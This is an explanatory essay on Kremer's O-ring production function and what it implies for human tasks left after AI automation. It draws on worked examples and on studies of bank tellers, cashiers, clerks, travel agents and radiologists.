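# O-ring complementarity and the value of the human tasks left after AI automation

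## Kremer's O-ring model and Autor's argument about the tasks left to people

O-ring complementarity is an idea in economics about work in which a mistake in any one of several steps can spoil the result. It implies that when machines take over some steps and do them well, good work on the steps left to people becomes more valuable. Economists have used it to explain why two centuries of automation have not put most people out of work, and they now use it in forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect jobs.

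Suppose a firm sells stone kitchen worktops. One worker measures each kitchen, and another cuts the stone but ruins one slab in four, so a quarter of the accurate measurements are wasted. Raising the number of accurate measurements from 90 to 100 in every hundred orders gives the firm 7.5 more worktops to sell. If the firm buys a machine that cuts every slab correctly, the same improvement gives it 10 more. The measurer's work has not changed, but getting a measurement right is worth a third more to the firm. Whether the measurer's pay also rises is a separate question, and most of the dispute is about that.

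### Kremer's production function

The O-ring model is named after a cheap rubber seal in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. The seal hardened and cracked in the cold the night before the launch in 1986, and the shuttle exploded soon after takeoff, killing its crew of seven. None of the shuttle's thousands of other components could make up for the failed seal. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) saw the same pattern in ordinary business. Clothes with slight flaws sell at half price, and a company with an excellent product, factory and accounts department can still fail because of bad marketing.

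He turned this into a production function, a formula that gives a firm's output from what the firm puts in:

E(y) = k^a × (q1 × q2 × ... × qn) × nB

- E(y) is expected output, meaning the average over many runs, since luck plays a part in whether any single product comes out right.
- n is the number of tasks. Kremer gives each task one worker, for simplicity.
- q1 to qn are the qualities of the tasks, each between 0 and 1. A quality is the fraction of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, when a given worker does that task. A worker with a quality of 0.95 might do the task perfectly 95 times in 100 and wreck the product the other five times, or might take 5% off its value every time.
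- k is the amount of capital, such as equipment and buildings. The exponent a, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output responds to it: 1% more capital gives about a% more output.
- B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if everybody did everything perfectly, so nB is the figure for the whole team.

Kremer's model depends on multiplying the qualities of the tasks together. Ten tasks each done at a quality of 0.95 yield only 0.60 of the maximum value, which is lower than the quality of any single task. Kremer also assumes that a firm cannot make up for low quality by hiring more workers, so two mediocre chefs cannot stand in for one good one.

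When a firm improves one task slightly, output rises by the size of the improvement times the product of all the other tasks' qualities, times k^a × nB. Each improvement is therefore worth more when the other tasks are done better. Economists call tasks complementary when doing one of them better raises the value of doing the others well.

Suppose a job has ten tasks and people do nine of them at a quality of 0.95. Then machines take over those nine.

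| Quality of each of the nine tasks | Product of the nine | Value of better work on the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (people) | 0.63 | starting point |
| 0.99 (good machines) | 0.91 | 45% higher |
| 0.90 (poor machines) | 0.39 | 39% lower |

In the last row, the machines do their tasks worse than people did. A firm might well install them anyway if they were cheap enough, and careful work on the tenth task would then be wasted more often. Under Kremer's formula, automation raises the value of the last human task only if the machines do their tasks better than people did.

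The table also holds capital fixed. Kremer's firms give better teams more capital, because a mistake wastes the use of expensive equipment, and this makes the effect larger. If a is one third and the rental price of capital doesn't change, the 45% becomes about 75%.

The formula also shows which task is most worth improving. If nine tasks run at 0.99 and the tenth at 0.5, a small improvement in the tenth adds about twice as much as an equal improvement in any other. The tenth task is then a bottleneck, meaning that it limits total output or quality however well people or machines do the others. In Kremer's analysis, halving the quality of two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, cuts output by 75%. It cuts the return to skill in every other task by the same proportion, which leaves people with less reason to train for them.

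Kremer notes an exception for critical tasks, such as flying an airplane, where a firm assigns a second worker as a backup in case the first fails. A better first worker then makes the second less valuable. By the same reasoning, a person whose only remaining task is to catch a machine's errors may become less valuable as the machine improves.

Kremer wanted to explain why skilled people tend to work with other skilled people, and why incomes differ so much between countries. He was not writing about automation, and machines enter his formula only through k, with no tasks or qualities of their own. Skilled people work together in his model because a firm with nine excellent workers has the most to gain from an excellent tenth and will outbid other firms for one. That would help explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks. Incomes differ so much because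 errors multiply, which turns small gaps in skill into large gaps in income. With ten tasks and a equal to one third, workers who are 5% better at everything earn about twice as much. Kremer was trying to account for gaps like the one between the United States and Bangladesh, where income per head differed by a factor of twenty even after adjusting for prices.

His model also fixes how income is divided. The owners of capital receive the fraction a of output, and workers receive the rest, called labour's share, regardless of the qualities. The 45% in the table is therefore the increase in the value of better work on the tenth task, not a forecast of wages. Forecasting wages would require a further assumption about who receives the income from the nine tasks that machines now do.

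### Autor's argument

David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied Kremer's model to automation. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, Autor (2015) asked why the share of the population in work rose over the twentieth century, even though farming fell from 41% of American employment in 1900 to 2% in 2000 and most new workplace technology aims to save labour. He answered that "tasks that cannot be substituted by automation are generally complemented by it". Most work needs several ingredients at once, such as technical mastery and intuitive judgment, and more of one does not remove the need for another. When one set of tasks is improved, the tasks that people still do almost necessarily become more valuable economically.

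Autor used the O-ring function to illustrate how the importance of one link in a chain depends on the others. An unreliable last link hardly matters if the other links are likely to fail anyway, but it matters a great deal if they are reliable. He concluded more broadly that automation raises the value of the human links when it makes the other links more reliable, cheaper or faster.

Of these, only the effect of reliability follows directly from Kremer's formula, where greater reliability means a higher q. A machine that does a step at the same quality for half the money doesn't change any q, so better work on the tenth task adds exactly as much to each product as before. Lower cost affects the remaining tasks through the market. The price of the product falls, and if customers buy more of it, the firm needs those tasks done more often.

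Speed can work the same way, by letting the firm produce more units. It can also free time for a worker who does several tasks, who may then do the others more carefully. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans gives the example of a radiologist who spends less time on routine triage and more on diagnosis. He and Avi Goldfarb have modelled this mechanism, which Kremer's model excludes because it assigns one worker to each task. For cost and speed, then, the O-ring formula is an analogy, and the argument depends on how customers and workers respond.

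Autor did not claim that workers always gain. He attached three qualifications, and they carry much of the weight.

Whether a worker gains from automation depends partly on which tasks the worker can supply. A construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will generally earn less as excavators spread, even though the machines make other workers' remaining tasks more valuable.

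Then there is the question of how easily other people can take up the same work. If the remaining tasks call for abilities that are plentiful elsewhere in the economy, newcomers arrive and hold wages down. Autor doubted that this usually cancels the whole gain, but he cited a case where it did. When American house prices rose, so many people became estate agents that the average agent earned no more than before. (His later work on expertise pursues this point.)

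The last qualification is about demand. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. As a product gets cheaper, people spend more on it in total if the elasticity is above one, but less if it is below one, in which case the industry may shrink as it becomes more productive. As people grow richer, they also buy more of some things than of others. Food's share of household spending has fallen as farms improved, while health care's share has risen.

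Weaving shows how much demand can grow after automation. The economist James Bessen (2015) reports in *Toil and Technology* that power looms removed 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weaving jobs increased. At 2% of the old labour per yard, output has to grow fiftyfold just to keep the same number of weavers employed. Bessen also notes that factory wages stagnated for decades before training and skills became standardized. Late in the century, weavers' pay rose sharply compared with other workers', as skills like minding several looms at once became valuable.

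Autor's own wage data are a good test of the qualifications, because he looked at two kinds of work that computers of the time could not do. Computers gave managers and professionals cheaper information to work with, demand for their services kept growing, and new entrants needed five to ten years of education. Cleaners, food service workers and home health aides were also hard to replace, but computers did little to help them, lower prices did not bring in much more spending, and almost anyone could enter these jobs. Between 1999 and 2007 employment in these service jobs grew faster than in any other group, while wages at the bottom of the skill ranking generally fell. Autor suspected that workers who had lost middle-skill jobs were moving in. The fall in wages counts against any simple version of the argument, since machines could not do these tasks and demand for them was growing.

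### Bank tellers before and after 2010

Autor's main example, taken from Bessen, is the bank teller. American banks began installing automated teller machines (ATMs) in the 1970s, and the number of machines rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010. ATMs dispense cash and accept deposits, which was most of what tellers did. The number of tellers still rose, from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, although tellers became a smaller share of the workforce.

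Bessen gives two reasons. First, ATMs made branches cheaper to run by reducing the number of tellers the average urban branch needed, from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Banks responded by opening more branches, and the number in urban areas rose by 43%. Autor adds that deregulation, which allowed banks more branches, also encouraged this. Second, the work changed. Tellers handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers and selling them credit cards, loans and investments, which banks called relationship banking.

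The branch figures do not fully explain the growth in teller jobs from 1980 to 2010. If tellers per branch fell from 20 to 13 while the number of branches rose by 43%, the total number of tellers fell by about 7%. On that rough arithmetic, new branches made up for most of the loss between 1988 and 2004, and the growth must have come partly from other years or from branches outside the cities.

Most of this also concerns cost and demand. Only relationship banking bears on whether the remaining tasks became more valuable, and there is little evidence that the job was transformed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, an official job profile from 2012, describes people who cash checks, count their drawers at the start and end of a shift, and refer interested customers to the sales staff. They needed a high school diploma and about a month of training. Their median pay in 2010 was $24,100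 a year, against $33,840 for all occupations. Autor's point about easy entry applies fairly well to them.

The number of tellers fell sharply after 2010. The 2012 profile listed 560,000 tellers in 2010 and projected 567,300 for 2020, but an employer survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics found 423,570 in May 2020. The 2026 edition of the bureau's *Tellers* gives 339,200 for 2025, 39% below the 2010 figure and about a third below Autor's figure for 1980. The bureau expects 294,500 by 2035.

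The decline had probably begun before Autor's end date, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*, put the number of tellers at 607,960. A separate household survey, the Bureau's *Employed full time*, shows a similar decline among full-time tellers, from 332,000 in 2010 to 163,000 in 2023, followed by a rise to 183,000 in 2025.

The United States had more than 90,000 bank branches at the peak in 2010 and had lost roughly 20,000 of them by 2023, according to Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025) in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*. In the longer paper behind that summary, *The Decline of Bank Branching*, they argue that deregulation was the main force reshaping the industry in the earlier period and that technology has been since. Customers who bank by phone have little use for a branch nearby. If deregulation was the main force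 in the earlier period, it is hard to say how much of the earlier growth in branches, if any, came from ATMs.

The teller case also reveals an unstated condition of the O-ring formula. The ATM replaced one task inside the branch, and the tasks around it could gain value as long as customers kept coming. Mobile banking let customers skip the visit, so the teller's remaining tasks lost their customers along with the automated ones. Autor had warned against treating the teller case as typical, and its later course supports his warning. The case still shows that employment can survive the automation of a job's central task for decades, but it no longer supports the idea that such a job is safe afterwards.

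Tasks can also become more valuable while jobs decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects newer ATMs to leave tellers with only the most complex customer service, so it expects banks to need fewer tellers. Median teller pay rose from 71% of the median for all occupations in 2010 to 84% in 2025, which would be consistent with tellers doing more valuable work. But cashiers' pay rose by about 78% over those years, as tellers' did, while the pay of receptionists, who had earned slightly more than tellers in 2010, rose by about 51%. The tellers who kept their jobs may be doing more valuable work, or they may have shared in a wider rise at the bottom of the pay scale. These figures are not enough to tell which.

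## Gans and Goldfarb's model of workers who concentrate on fewer tasks

When ATMs took over cash handling, tellers had more time for customers. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model this effect with a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

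Bessen, Denk and Meng had already modeled how automation raises the return to skill on the remaining tasks in *The Remainder Effect* (2022). Gans and Goldfarb also account for the worker's time, which is why, in their model, a machine can improve the product even if it does a task worse than the worker did.

### The model step by step

The economics newsletter aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, sets out the model in a few lines of algebra.

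- A job has n tasks, and output is the product of their qualities, as in Kremer's formula.
- The worker has h hours to divide among the tasks.
- A task done by hand has a quality of a times the hours spent on it. Here a stands for the worker's productivity, which is the same in every task.
- The firm can rent a machine for any task at a cost of r. The machine works at a fixed quality θ (theta) and needs none of the worker's time.

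Before automation the worker does best to split the hours evenly, because a product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal (5 × 5 is more than 6 × 4). Each task gets h/n hours and reaches a quality of ah/n, so output is

(ah/n)^n

Machines then take over k of the tasks. The worker spreads the same h hours over the n−k tasks that remain, and output becomes

θ^k × (ah/(n−k))^(n−k)

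Write q for the old manual quality, ah/n. Dividing the second expression by the first gives the factor by which output changes:

(θ/q)^k × (n/(n−k))^(n−k)

The first part is the gain or loss from replacing the worker's quality with the machine's. The second part is the gain from focus, and it is above one whenever the worker keeps at least one task. Output rises if the two multiply to more than one, which means

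θ/q > ((n−k)/n)^((n−k)/k)

If a machine takes over one of a job's ten tasks, the worker can spend 11% more time on each of the other nine. The quality of each rises by 11%, and the nine improvements multiply to 2.58. Output therefore rises if the machine's quality exceeds 1/2.58, or 0.39, of the worker's old quality. The threshold is 0.50 if machines take five tasks and 0.77 if they take nine, because more of the product then depends on the machines and fewer tasks benefit from the extra time. In Kremer's model, each worker does only one task, so automation gives no gain from focus and the threshold is always one.

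### Three results

Gans and Goldfarb draw three results from the focus mechanism. The first is that automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so a firm cannot judge each task separately. Two forces are at work. Each machine frees time that raises the quality of the manual tasks, and the more valuable the whole product becomes, the more the next improvement adds. But the worker also gets better at the tasks that remain, so a machine of given quality compares less and less well. Suppose again that the job has ten tasks, and that the machines are exactly as good as the worker was at the start. One machine raises output 2.6-fold and six raise it 39-fold, but with nine machines output is only 10 times what it was. After the sixth, the worker has so much time for each remaining task that handing over another one lowers output. (A 39-fold increase ought to arouse suspicion,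 and the assumption behind it is weak.)

Their second result is that firms may adopt several machines at once, even if the machines improve gradually. Suppose renting each machine costs as much as the whole job originally produced. This table shows output minus rent for the same ten-task job, with the original output set to 1.

| Machines rented | Machine quality 0.68 of the worker's | Machine quality 0.70 of the worker's |
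|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 1.15 |

At 0.68 the firm does best without machines. At 0.70 renting one or two machines would still lose money, but renting three is worthwhile, so a small improvement takes the firm from no machines to three. A manager who tested the machines one at a time would reject them all.

There is some evidence that firms adopt AI in bundles. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, found that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring steps. In their model, a firm may give AI a step that people do better because the step belongs to a chain that AI handles from end to end. But the firms in that model are minimizing costs. Neighbouring steps are also often alike, so AI may suit both. The finding is consistent with bundled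 adoption, but it doesn't show that Gans and Goldfarb's explanation is correct.

The third result is that labour income can, but need not, rise under partial automation, because automation raises the value of the bottleneck tasks that people still do. Suppose that pay depends on how much one more hour of work adds to output. Working 1% more time raises output by about 10% when a worker does ten manual tasks, because all ten improve, but by only 1% when one manual task is left. Automation therefore has to raise output a good deal before an hour of work becomes more valuable. In the ten-task job, this requires machine quality above 0.43 of the worker's old quality if machines take one task, 0.57 if they take five, and 1.00 if they take nine.

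With one task left, the machines have to be better than the worker was, as in Kremer's model. If they reach only 0.9 of the old quality, the firm gets more output but an hour of the worker's time is worth less than before. This assumes that the product's price stays the same and that a person is still needed for the last task. Gans considers the effect on wages less predictable once full automation becomes credible.

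### What exposure scores leave out

Gans and Goldfarb use their model to challenge a popular way of forecasting job losses, which relies on exposure, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. In the best-known estimate, *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues counted a task as directly exposed if access to a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half. They found that about 80% of American workers could see at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% could see half or more affected. aleximas points out that the study measured where AI could be useful, not how many jobs it would eliminate. Many readers still took the figures as a forecast of job losses.

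Reading a score of 50% as half a job lost assumes that tasks are separable, so that automating one doesn't affect the others. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker who hands five of ten tasks to machines works as many hours as before and spends twice as long on each of the other five, so the firm still needs a full-time worker. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices that add up task scores "will overstate displacement when tasks are complements".

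That is too strong as a general rule. If a firm's workers all become more productive, it needs as many of them only if customers want the extra output. The scores can also understate the danger. If firms adopt AI tools in bundles, a job may look safe until a whole bundle becomes worth buying. A driver may have only one exposed task, but that task may be most of the job. Gans's own later account is more moderate. He treats exposure as a guide to where to look, and warns that two occupations with the same average exposure can differ greatly if one has it concentrated in a few tasks and the other has it spread across the whole job.

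### How much better work gets with more time

The weakest part of the model is its assumption that quality rises in proportion to time without limit. A worker who spends ten times as long on a task does it ten times as well, which is why six mediocre machines could raise output 39-fold. In Kremer's model, quality can't exceed 1, which means perfect work. If the worker already does every task at 0.95, extra time can improve each one by about 5% at most.

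The next table shows how much this matters in a ten-task job by listing the machine quality needed for output to rise, as a fraction of the worker's old quality. In the middle column, quality grows with the square root of time, so quadrupling the time doubles the quality. In the last column, the freed time makes all the remaining work perfect, which is a generous assumption.

| Tasks automated | Quality proportional to time | Quality grows with the square root of time | Worker already at 0.95 out of 1 |
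|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

When machines take over most of a careful worker's tasks, the benefit of focusing on the rest nearly disappears, so the machines must be about as good as the worker was. A poor machine is tolerable if it takes over a single task, but only because the worker's quality on the other nine rises from 0.95 to perfect.

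The focus mechanism is therefore most plausible for work that people do badly for lack of time. Gans gives the examples of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and more on a difficult negotiation, and a lawyer who gives more care to strategy after handing over document review. He limits the claim to work whose quality depends on attention. Once the measurer has measured a kitchen correctly, another hour of measuring adds nothing. The measurer could visit more kitchens instead, but that would increase quantity rather than quality, and the firm would have to find the customers.

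### What workers do with freed time

The model also assumes that workers put all the freed time into their remaining tasks. The cleanest test of what happens when a machine takes over one of a worker's tasks is a field experiment that Gong and Png (2023) report in *Automation Enables Specialization*. They ran it in four Singapore supermarkets that had two kinds of checkout. At the conventional counters, cashiers scanned and packed the shopping and took payment. At the others, they only scanned and packed, and customers paid at a machine.

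Over 38 days, managers rotated the cashiers among the counters daily, so Gong and Png could compare each cashier's work with and without payment duty. Their data covered 38 cashiers and 152,246 transactions. Cashiers scanned 10.9% faster when they did not have to take payment, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 17%. The slower cashiers improved the most. In the raw averages, however, cashiers were slower without payment duty, scanning 14.0 items a minute compared with 14.7 with it. Gong and Png attribute this to outliers, and the gain becomes statistically clear only after they allow for differences between stores or between cashiers.

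Gong and Png calculate that removing payment would by itself let a cashier serve 1.88 customers a minute instead of 1.52. The faster scanning raises that to 2.11, a further gain more than 60% as large as the first.

This supports the claim that automating one task can improve work on another, but the mechanism differs somewhat from the one in Gans and Goldfarb's model. Their worker spends longer on each remaining task, whereas the cashiers spent less time on each customer's shopping. Gong and Png's explanation is that taking payment is tiring, so people who do less of it find it easier to scan quickly. They found that at conventional counters a cashier who scanned 1% faster took about 0.66% longer over payment. The experiment measured speed but not mistakes. It also didn't test the effect on wages, since the cashiers earned a monthly salary plus a bonus tied to the whole group's profit.

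Cashiers also spent some of the freed time away from the checkout. They spent about 103 minutes of a shift at the scan-only counters, compared with 128 at conventional ones, while serving a similar number of customers. When managers closed a counter, they sent its cashier to pack at other counters or stack shelves.

Workers with more control over their day may keep the time AI saves for themselves. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed a representative sample of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Among those who had used generative AI for work in the previous week, it had cut working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Suh and Oh also asked respondents to rate their current output against a pre-AI level of 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was practically zero (0.008). They conclude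 that workers took the gains mainly as leisure on the job.

If that is right, it is a problem for the focus mechanism, which depends on workers putting the saved time into their remaining tasks. But the survey asked about the volume of output, and a lawyer who used the spare hour to write a better brief would still have produced one brief. The answers are also people's own estimates. About half of the users reported hardly any change in their time, and more than a third said their output had fallen, often because they were not yet used to the tools, which have improved a great deal since mid-2025. The survey does show that saved time does not always become extra output. The supermarket may differ simply because a cashier has a queue waiting.

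People who keep working may not choose the tasks that matter most to the employer, either. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans 2026), workers put extra, unpaid time into tasks they enjoy. Two people with identical payroll records can therefore work different hours on different tasks. A software engineer who saves time on bug reports might spend it improving a favourite tool, whether or not that tool is the bottleneck.

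In a larger study, *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) look at employment instead of time use. Their premise is that workers can shift their effort only if automation leaves them other tasks. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast the automatic telephone exchange, which displaced operators, with a tool that fills in expense reports for academic economists, who have plenty of other work. Hampole and colleagues tested this idea on American firms between 2010 and 2023. They used résumés to find the employees who built AI applications at each firm, and text-comparison software to match those applications to the tasks in each occupation. They then measured the average exposure of an occupation's tasks and how concentrated that exposure was in a few of them.

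Raising average exposure by one standard deviation, a typical-sized difference between jobs, cut an occupation's share of employment within the firm by about 14.5% over five years, while raising concentration by one standard deviation increased that share by about 7.5%. Firms that adopt AI differ from other firms in many ways, so Hampole and colleagues based these estimates on differences in how easily firms could hire AI specialists, which depended on the universities they had traditionally recruited from.

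This is the best support so far for the view that how exposure is spread across tasks matters as well as the amount, which a simple average misses. It is weaker support for the O-ring formula, because the study did not observe whether people did their remaining tasks better, and employment could also hold up if they only did more of them. The protection was also partial. Within firms, employment in highly exposed occupations still fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed, although growth at the firms adopting AI offset this across the economy.

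The data largely predate generative AI, and generative AI may be less favourable to workers on both measures. Much of the earlier software did one narrow task, like filing expenses. A general-purpose language model can help with drafting, analysis and correspondence in the same job, which would raise average exposure while spreading it over more tasks. Hampole and colleagues expect the same economic forces to keep operating, but a worker whose tasks are nearly all exposed has few other tasks to spend the saved time on.

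## The view that the gain depends on scarce skills, inseparable tasks and demand

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a popular version of the argument. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, "then everyone does the 10% of the job", and that 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. He had spent much of the previous year warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office work. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei took the idea from the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok, and that he immediately added two caveats: AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, and companies may choose to do the same work with fewer people.

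Gans replied in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers in this position might have less legal work to do, and clients might need fewer of them. He did not reject Amodei's reading, since the last 10% may be the kind of bottleneck that he and Goldfarb describe. But their model is about how much one worker's output improves. Whether the job grows or shrinks also depends on who else can do the last 10%, whether the firm can split it off, whether customers want more of the product, and how much the firm would gain by automating it too.

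### Scarce skills

Autor asked in 2015 who else could do the remaining work. Autor and Thompson (2025) build a model around that question in *Expertise*. They define expertise as the know-how that a worker needs for a particular task and that keeps out people who lack it. In their model, everyone in an occupation has to do every task that machines don't, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter.

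If machines take over a job's easy tasks, workers spend their time on the hard ones. Pay rises, and employment falls relative to other occupations because fewer people qualify for the more demanding job. If machines take over the hard tasks, less expert people can do what is left, so employment rises and pay falls.

Autor and Thompson multiply the contributions of a job's tasks, much as Kremer does, and in their model too automation makes people more productive at the remaining tasks. But pay can still fall if newcomers can easily take up the work. This result is consistent with the O-ring formula, but it contradicts the inference that workers will be paid more because their remaining tasks have become more valuable.

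To test the model, they compared official descriptions of American jobs from 1977 and 2018. Nearly all the wording had changed, so they matched tasks using software that represents the meaning of a text as numbers. They counted a 1977 task with no close match in 2018 as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 as added. They judged how expert a task was by its vocabulary, assuming that uncommon words tied to one field usually indicate specialized knowledge. Dispatchers, for example, lost the expert task of rerouting telegraph and submarine cable circuits, while proofreaders lost the simple task of laying proof and copy side by side.

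Autor and Thompson then looked at wages and employment in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. When an occupation's expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation in a decade, its wages grew by about 1.8% more over that decade and its employment by about 5% less. In occupations that gained tasks, both wages and employment tended to rise. In a stricter test, Autor and Thompson used only the 1977 job descriptions to calculate how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks. These calculated changes predicted the later changes in pay and employment in the directions they expected.

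Their main example is a pair of clerical jobs. Computers took over routine work in both, so the two jobs would have had similar exposure scores. But accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost tasks like computing prices and kept the counting, stocking and weighing.

| Occupation | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
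|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' hourly pay rose by 39% after inflation, while nearly a third of the jobs disappeared. Hourly pay multiplied by the number of workers was about 5% lower than in 1980, so the clerks as a group did not gain.

It isn't clear that individual clerks gained either. Average pay would rise anyway if the less skilled clerks left, and Autor and Thompson could not reliably separate that effect from pay rises for individual clerks. They also concede that employment may have fallen because clerks became so productive that firms had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Their model rules this out by assuming an elasticity of demand above one.

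The measure of expertise is also crude (it ranks dental assistants well above computer scientists), and changes in expertise alone account for only about 4% of the differences in wage growth between occupations. The pattern across the 303 occupations is good evidence that it matters which tasks machines take over, but it is a poor basis for predicting what will happen to any one job.

Averages for an occupation also hide differences between the people in it. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026) models workers as differing in which tasks they are good at, so automation favours those who are good at the tasks that remain. Freund and Mann project that moderate exposure to generative AI benefits workers on average.

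### Strong and weak bundles

Firms can often divide up the tasks left in a job, whereas Autor and Thompson assume that one person has to do them all. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, model a job with two tasks, where AI can either help a person with one task or do it alone and leave the person the other. The outcome depends on the cost of separating the tasks. If the cost is low, the job is a weak bundle. AI then takes over one task, which narrows the human job, and it displaces labour if demand for the product is inelastic enough. If the cost is high, the job is a strong bundle. AI improves the work, but the firm still needs a person for both tasks, and workers keep their share of the revenue.

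In *The task is not the job*, a post on his newsletter Silicon Continent, Garicano gives three reasons why the tasks in a job may stay bundled. First, customers are unpredictable, so a routine call about a bug may turn into a harder problem with the account, and passing callers back and forth between AI and people is expensive. Second, doing one task can make a person better at another, as when a radiologist who has spoken with the patient reads the scan more accurately. Third, if AI drafts a document that a person signs, it's hard to say afterwards who caused a mistake, so clients and regulators want someone to be responsible for all of the work.

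His example of a weak bundle is the travel agent. Online booking separated flights and hotels from the rest of the job at little cost. As with the accounting clerks, far fewer workers remain, and they earn more. American travel agent employment is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak, while average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025, as the remaining agents moved into planning luxury trips.

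Separability limits the O-ring argument without contradicting it. Kremer's formula gives the same value for good work on the last task regardless of who does the others. The focus mechanism is more vulnerable to separability because it requires workers who lose some tasks to keep the rest. If a firm can collect the leftover tasks of ten people and give them to two, nobody uses freed time to do them better. In Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano himself warns that the real threat to workers is unbundling, not automation. As coordination gets easier, AI takes over more of each job and leaves work that many people could do.

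A weakness of the theory is that nobody has a good way to measure a bundle's strength in advance. Garicano treats the bookkeeping clerk's work as a weak bundle, while Autor and Thompson treat nearly the same occupation as one whose remaining tasks cannot be separated. Both accounts fit the fall in employment. A job's survival is also weak evidence that its bundle is strong, as radiology shows.

### Radiologists in the United States and China

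In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete within a decade. He has since said that he meant only the analysis of images. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune in 2026 that the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10% over ten years, and the magazine put their pay at about $571,000. This is consistent with a radiologist's tasks forming a strong bundle. Gans points out in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that diagnosis takes only about a third of a radiologist's time. The rest is spent overseeing scans, advising other doctors and teaching.

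There are other explanations. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* emphasizes legal barriers, because patients could not legally use any of ten randomly chosen AI radiology products themselves. It also notes that the supply of radiologists is artificially limited, so demand for them could fall without reducing their numbers. In Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Deena Mousa argues that the models do worse in hospitals than in tests because their training data leave out blurry and ambiguous images. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in a comment that the blogger Simon Willison reproduced in 2025, knew of no task at which radiologists still beat AI, and suspected that it was a mistake to treat a job as a bundle of tasks.

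The most useful comparison is a case in China that had the opposite outcome, which Li, one of the three economists behind the bundle model, helped to document. In *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*, Gong, Li and Liu (2026) studied iKang, which runs more than 150 health check-up centres. Its radiologists mostly read scans, and another doctor combined their findings with the patient's other results and wrote the final report.

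iKang began testing AI in 2021 and extended it to every branch in 2025. The AI reads each scan first and marks suspicious areas, and a radiologist then reads the full scan and makes the decision. By the company's estimate, this cut reading time by about half. iKang moved most of the reading to 16 regional centres and reduced its radiologists from 400 to 160, while still handling about 8 million images a year. Halving the reading time would by itself have reduced the number only to about 200. The rest presumably came from pooling the work, and from bonuses that iKang introduced for reading more.

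The 160 radiologists who stayed were generally the more experienced ones. Much as the O-ring argument would suggest, their judgment mattered more once AI did the first pass, and they earned more. iKang raised their basic pay and rewarded sustained accuracy, and the rate of missed diagnoses fell. But the company had no more scans to read than before, and it now employs 240 fewer radiologists. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows in theory that bundling tasks can protect the top job while the less expert role that used to include the automated task disappears.

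### Steps that AI takes because of their neighbours

In the model by Demirer and colleagues, a firm may give AI even some tasks that people do better, because this can reduce the amount of checking. When AI does a single step, a person has to check the result, but when it does several in a row, a person can check just the last one. This differs from a natural reading of the O-ring argument, in which people keep the tasks they do better than machines.

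Suppose an analyst can run an analysis by hand in 15 minutes and write the report on it in an hour. AI gets each step right nine times in ten, and a failure means starting again. Checking its output takes 20 minutes, whether it has done one step or both. The analysis alone is faster by hand, because checking AI's version would take about 22 minutes on average, including retries. Doing the analysis by hand and letting AI write the report takes about 37 minutes. If AI does both, it succeeds 81% of the time, so checking takes about 25 minutes on average. The firm therefore saves time by giving AI both steps, even though the analyst does the analysis faster.

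Here Kremer's multiplication favours automation. A chain of ten steps succeeds only 35% of the time if each step is 90% reliable, but 90% of the time if each is 99% reliable. Improving the AI at one step makes it more worthwhile to give it the next, including steps that would otherwise have been the human bottleneck.

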